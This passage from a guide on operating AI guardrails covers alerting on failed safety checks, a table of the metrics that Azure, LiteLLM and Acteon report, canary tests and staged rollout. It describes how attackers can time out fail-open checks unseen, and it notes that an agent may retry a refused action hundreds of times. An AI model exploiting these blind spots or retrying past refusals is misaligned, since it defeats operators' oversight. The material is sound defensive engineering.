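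If an attacker makes a fail-open check time out, the number of blocked requests stays flat or falls, so a dashboard that tracks only the block rate may show no sign of the attack or suggest that attacks have declined. Penserai therefore recommends alerting on errors before looking at the block rate.

Its example alert goes off when errors exceed 0.1 per second over five minutes. That rate is 8,640 errors a day, so a shop with 5,000 evenly spread checks a day would get no alert even if every check failed. For small products, it works better to set the threshold as a percentage of checks that fail, with a minimum number of requests so that a single error at night doesn't trigger it. A very small shop could send an alert after three failed checks in a row.

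Products differ in how much of this they report:

| Product | Sign that a check failed | Other useful figures | What the operator has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | An error object in the filter results of a successful response | Volume sent for safety checks, volume blocked, block rate | A count of the error objects |
| LiteLLM | An error counter with the type of error; with Gray Swan, a log status of "guardrail_failed_to_respond" | Guardrail runs by status, latency | A comparison with all gateway requests |
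| Acteon | An error counter | Counters for allowed and denied actions | The number of actions that needed a check, and latency |

Microsoft lists the Azure volumes among the metrics for its monitoring service. The volume sent for safety checks appears, from its name, to count requests sent to the filter rather than verdicts returned. An operator who relied on it could miss a filter outage, so the application should count the error objects itself.

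None of these counters detects a check that runs, approves everything and reports success. A program can catch this failure by sending a harmless marked phrase, like the one in the coverage test, every few minutes and raising an alert if the product doesn't block it. The program needs an account that can't trigger real actions, and the operator should leave its requests out of the block rate.

The records should also include the exact version of any judge model. In Yang's study, the provider ran 50 of one judge's 112 batches on a different model version from the one Yang had requested. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the response's model-name field. If the block rate jumps overnight, checking this field can save the operator from searching the product's own code for the cause.

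### Introducing a new check

TrueFoundry recommends rolling out a check in three stages. The check first only records violations, then blocks them but lets requests through when the check itself fails, and finally blocks in both cases. Recording is a good start because it shows false positives on real traffic without affecting customers, but it protects nothing. A team launching a new agent should keep its dangerous tools off, or require a person's approval to use them, until the check can block.

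The middle stage fails open, so it suits checks for rude or off-topic answers but not checks on irreversible actions. For irreversible actions, the team can measure errors and delays during the recording stage, fix the common causes, and then go straight to full blocking. Before it starts blocking, it should test refusals on a copy of the product, because recording alone doesn't show how customers or agents react to them. For example, an agent might retry a refused action hundreds of times.

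Each stage can begin with a small group. TrueFoundry lets administrators attach guardrails to particular users, models or tools, so the shop could turn on blocking for its employees before its customers. Each stage also needs a condition for moving to the next, such as a week in which staff have reviewed every flagged request and found fewer than one false positive per thousand messages. Without such a condition, a check can easily stay in recording mode indefinitely.
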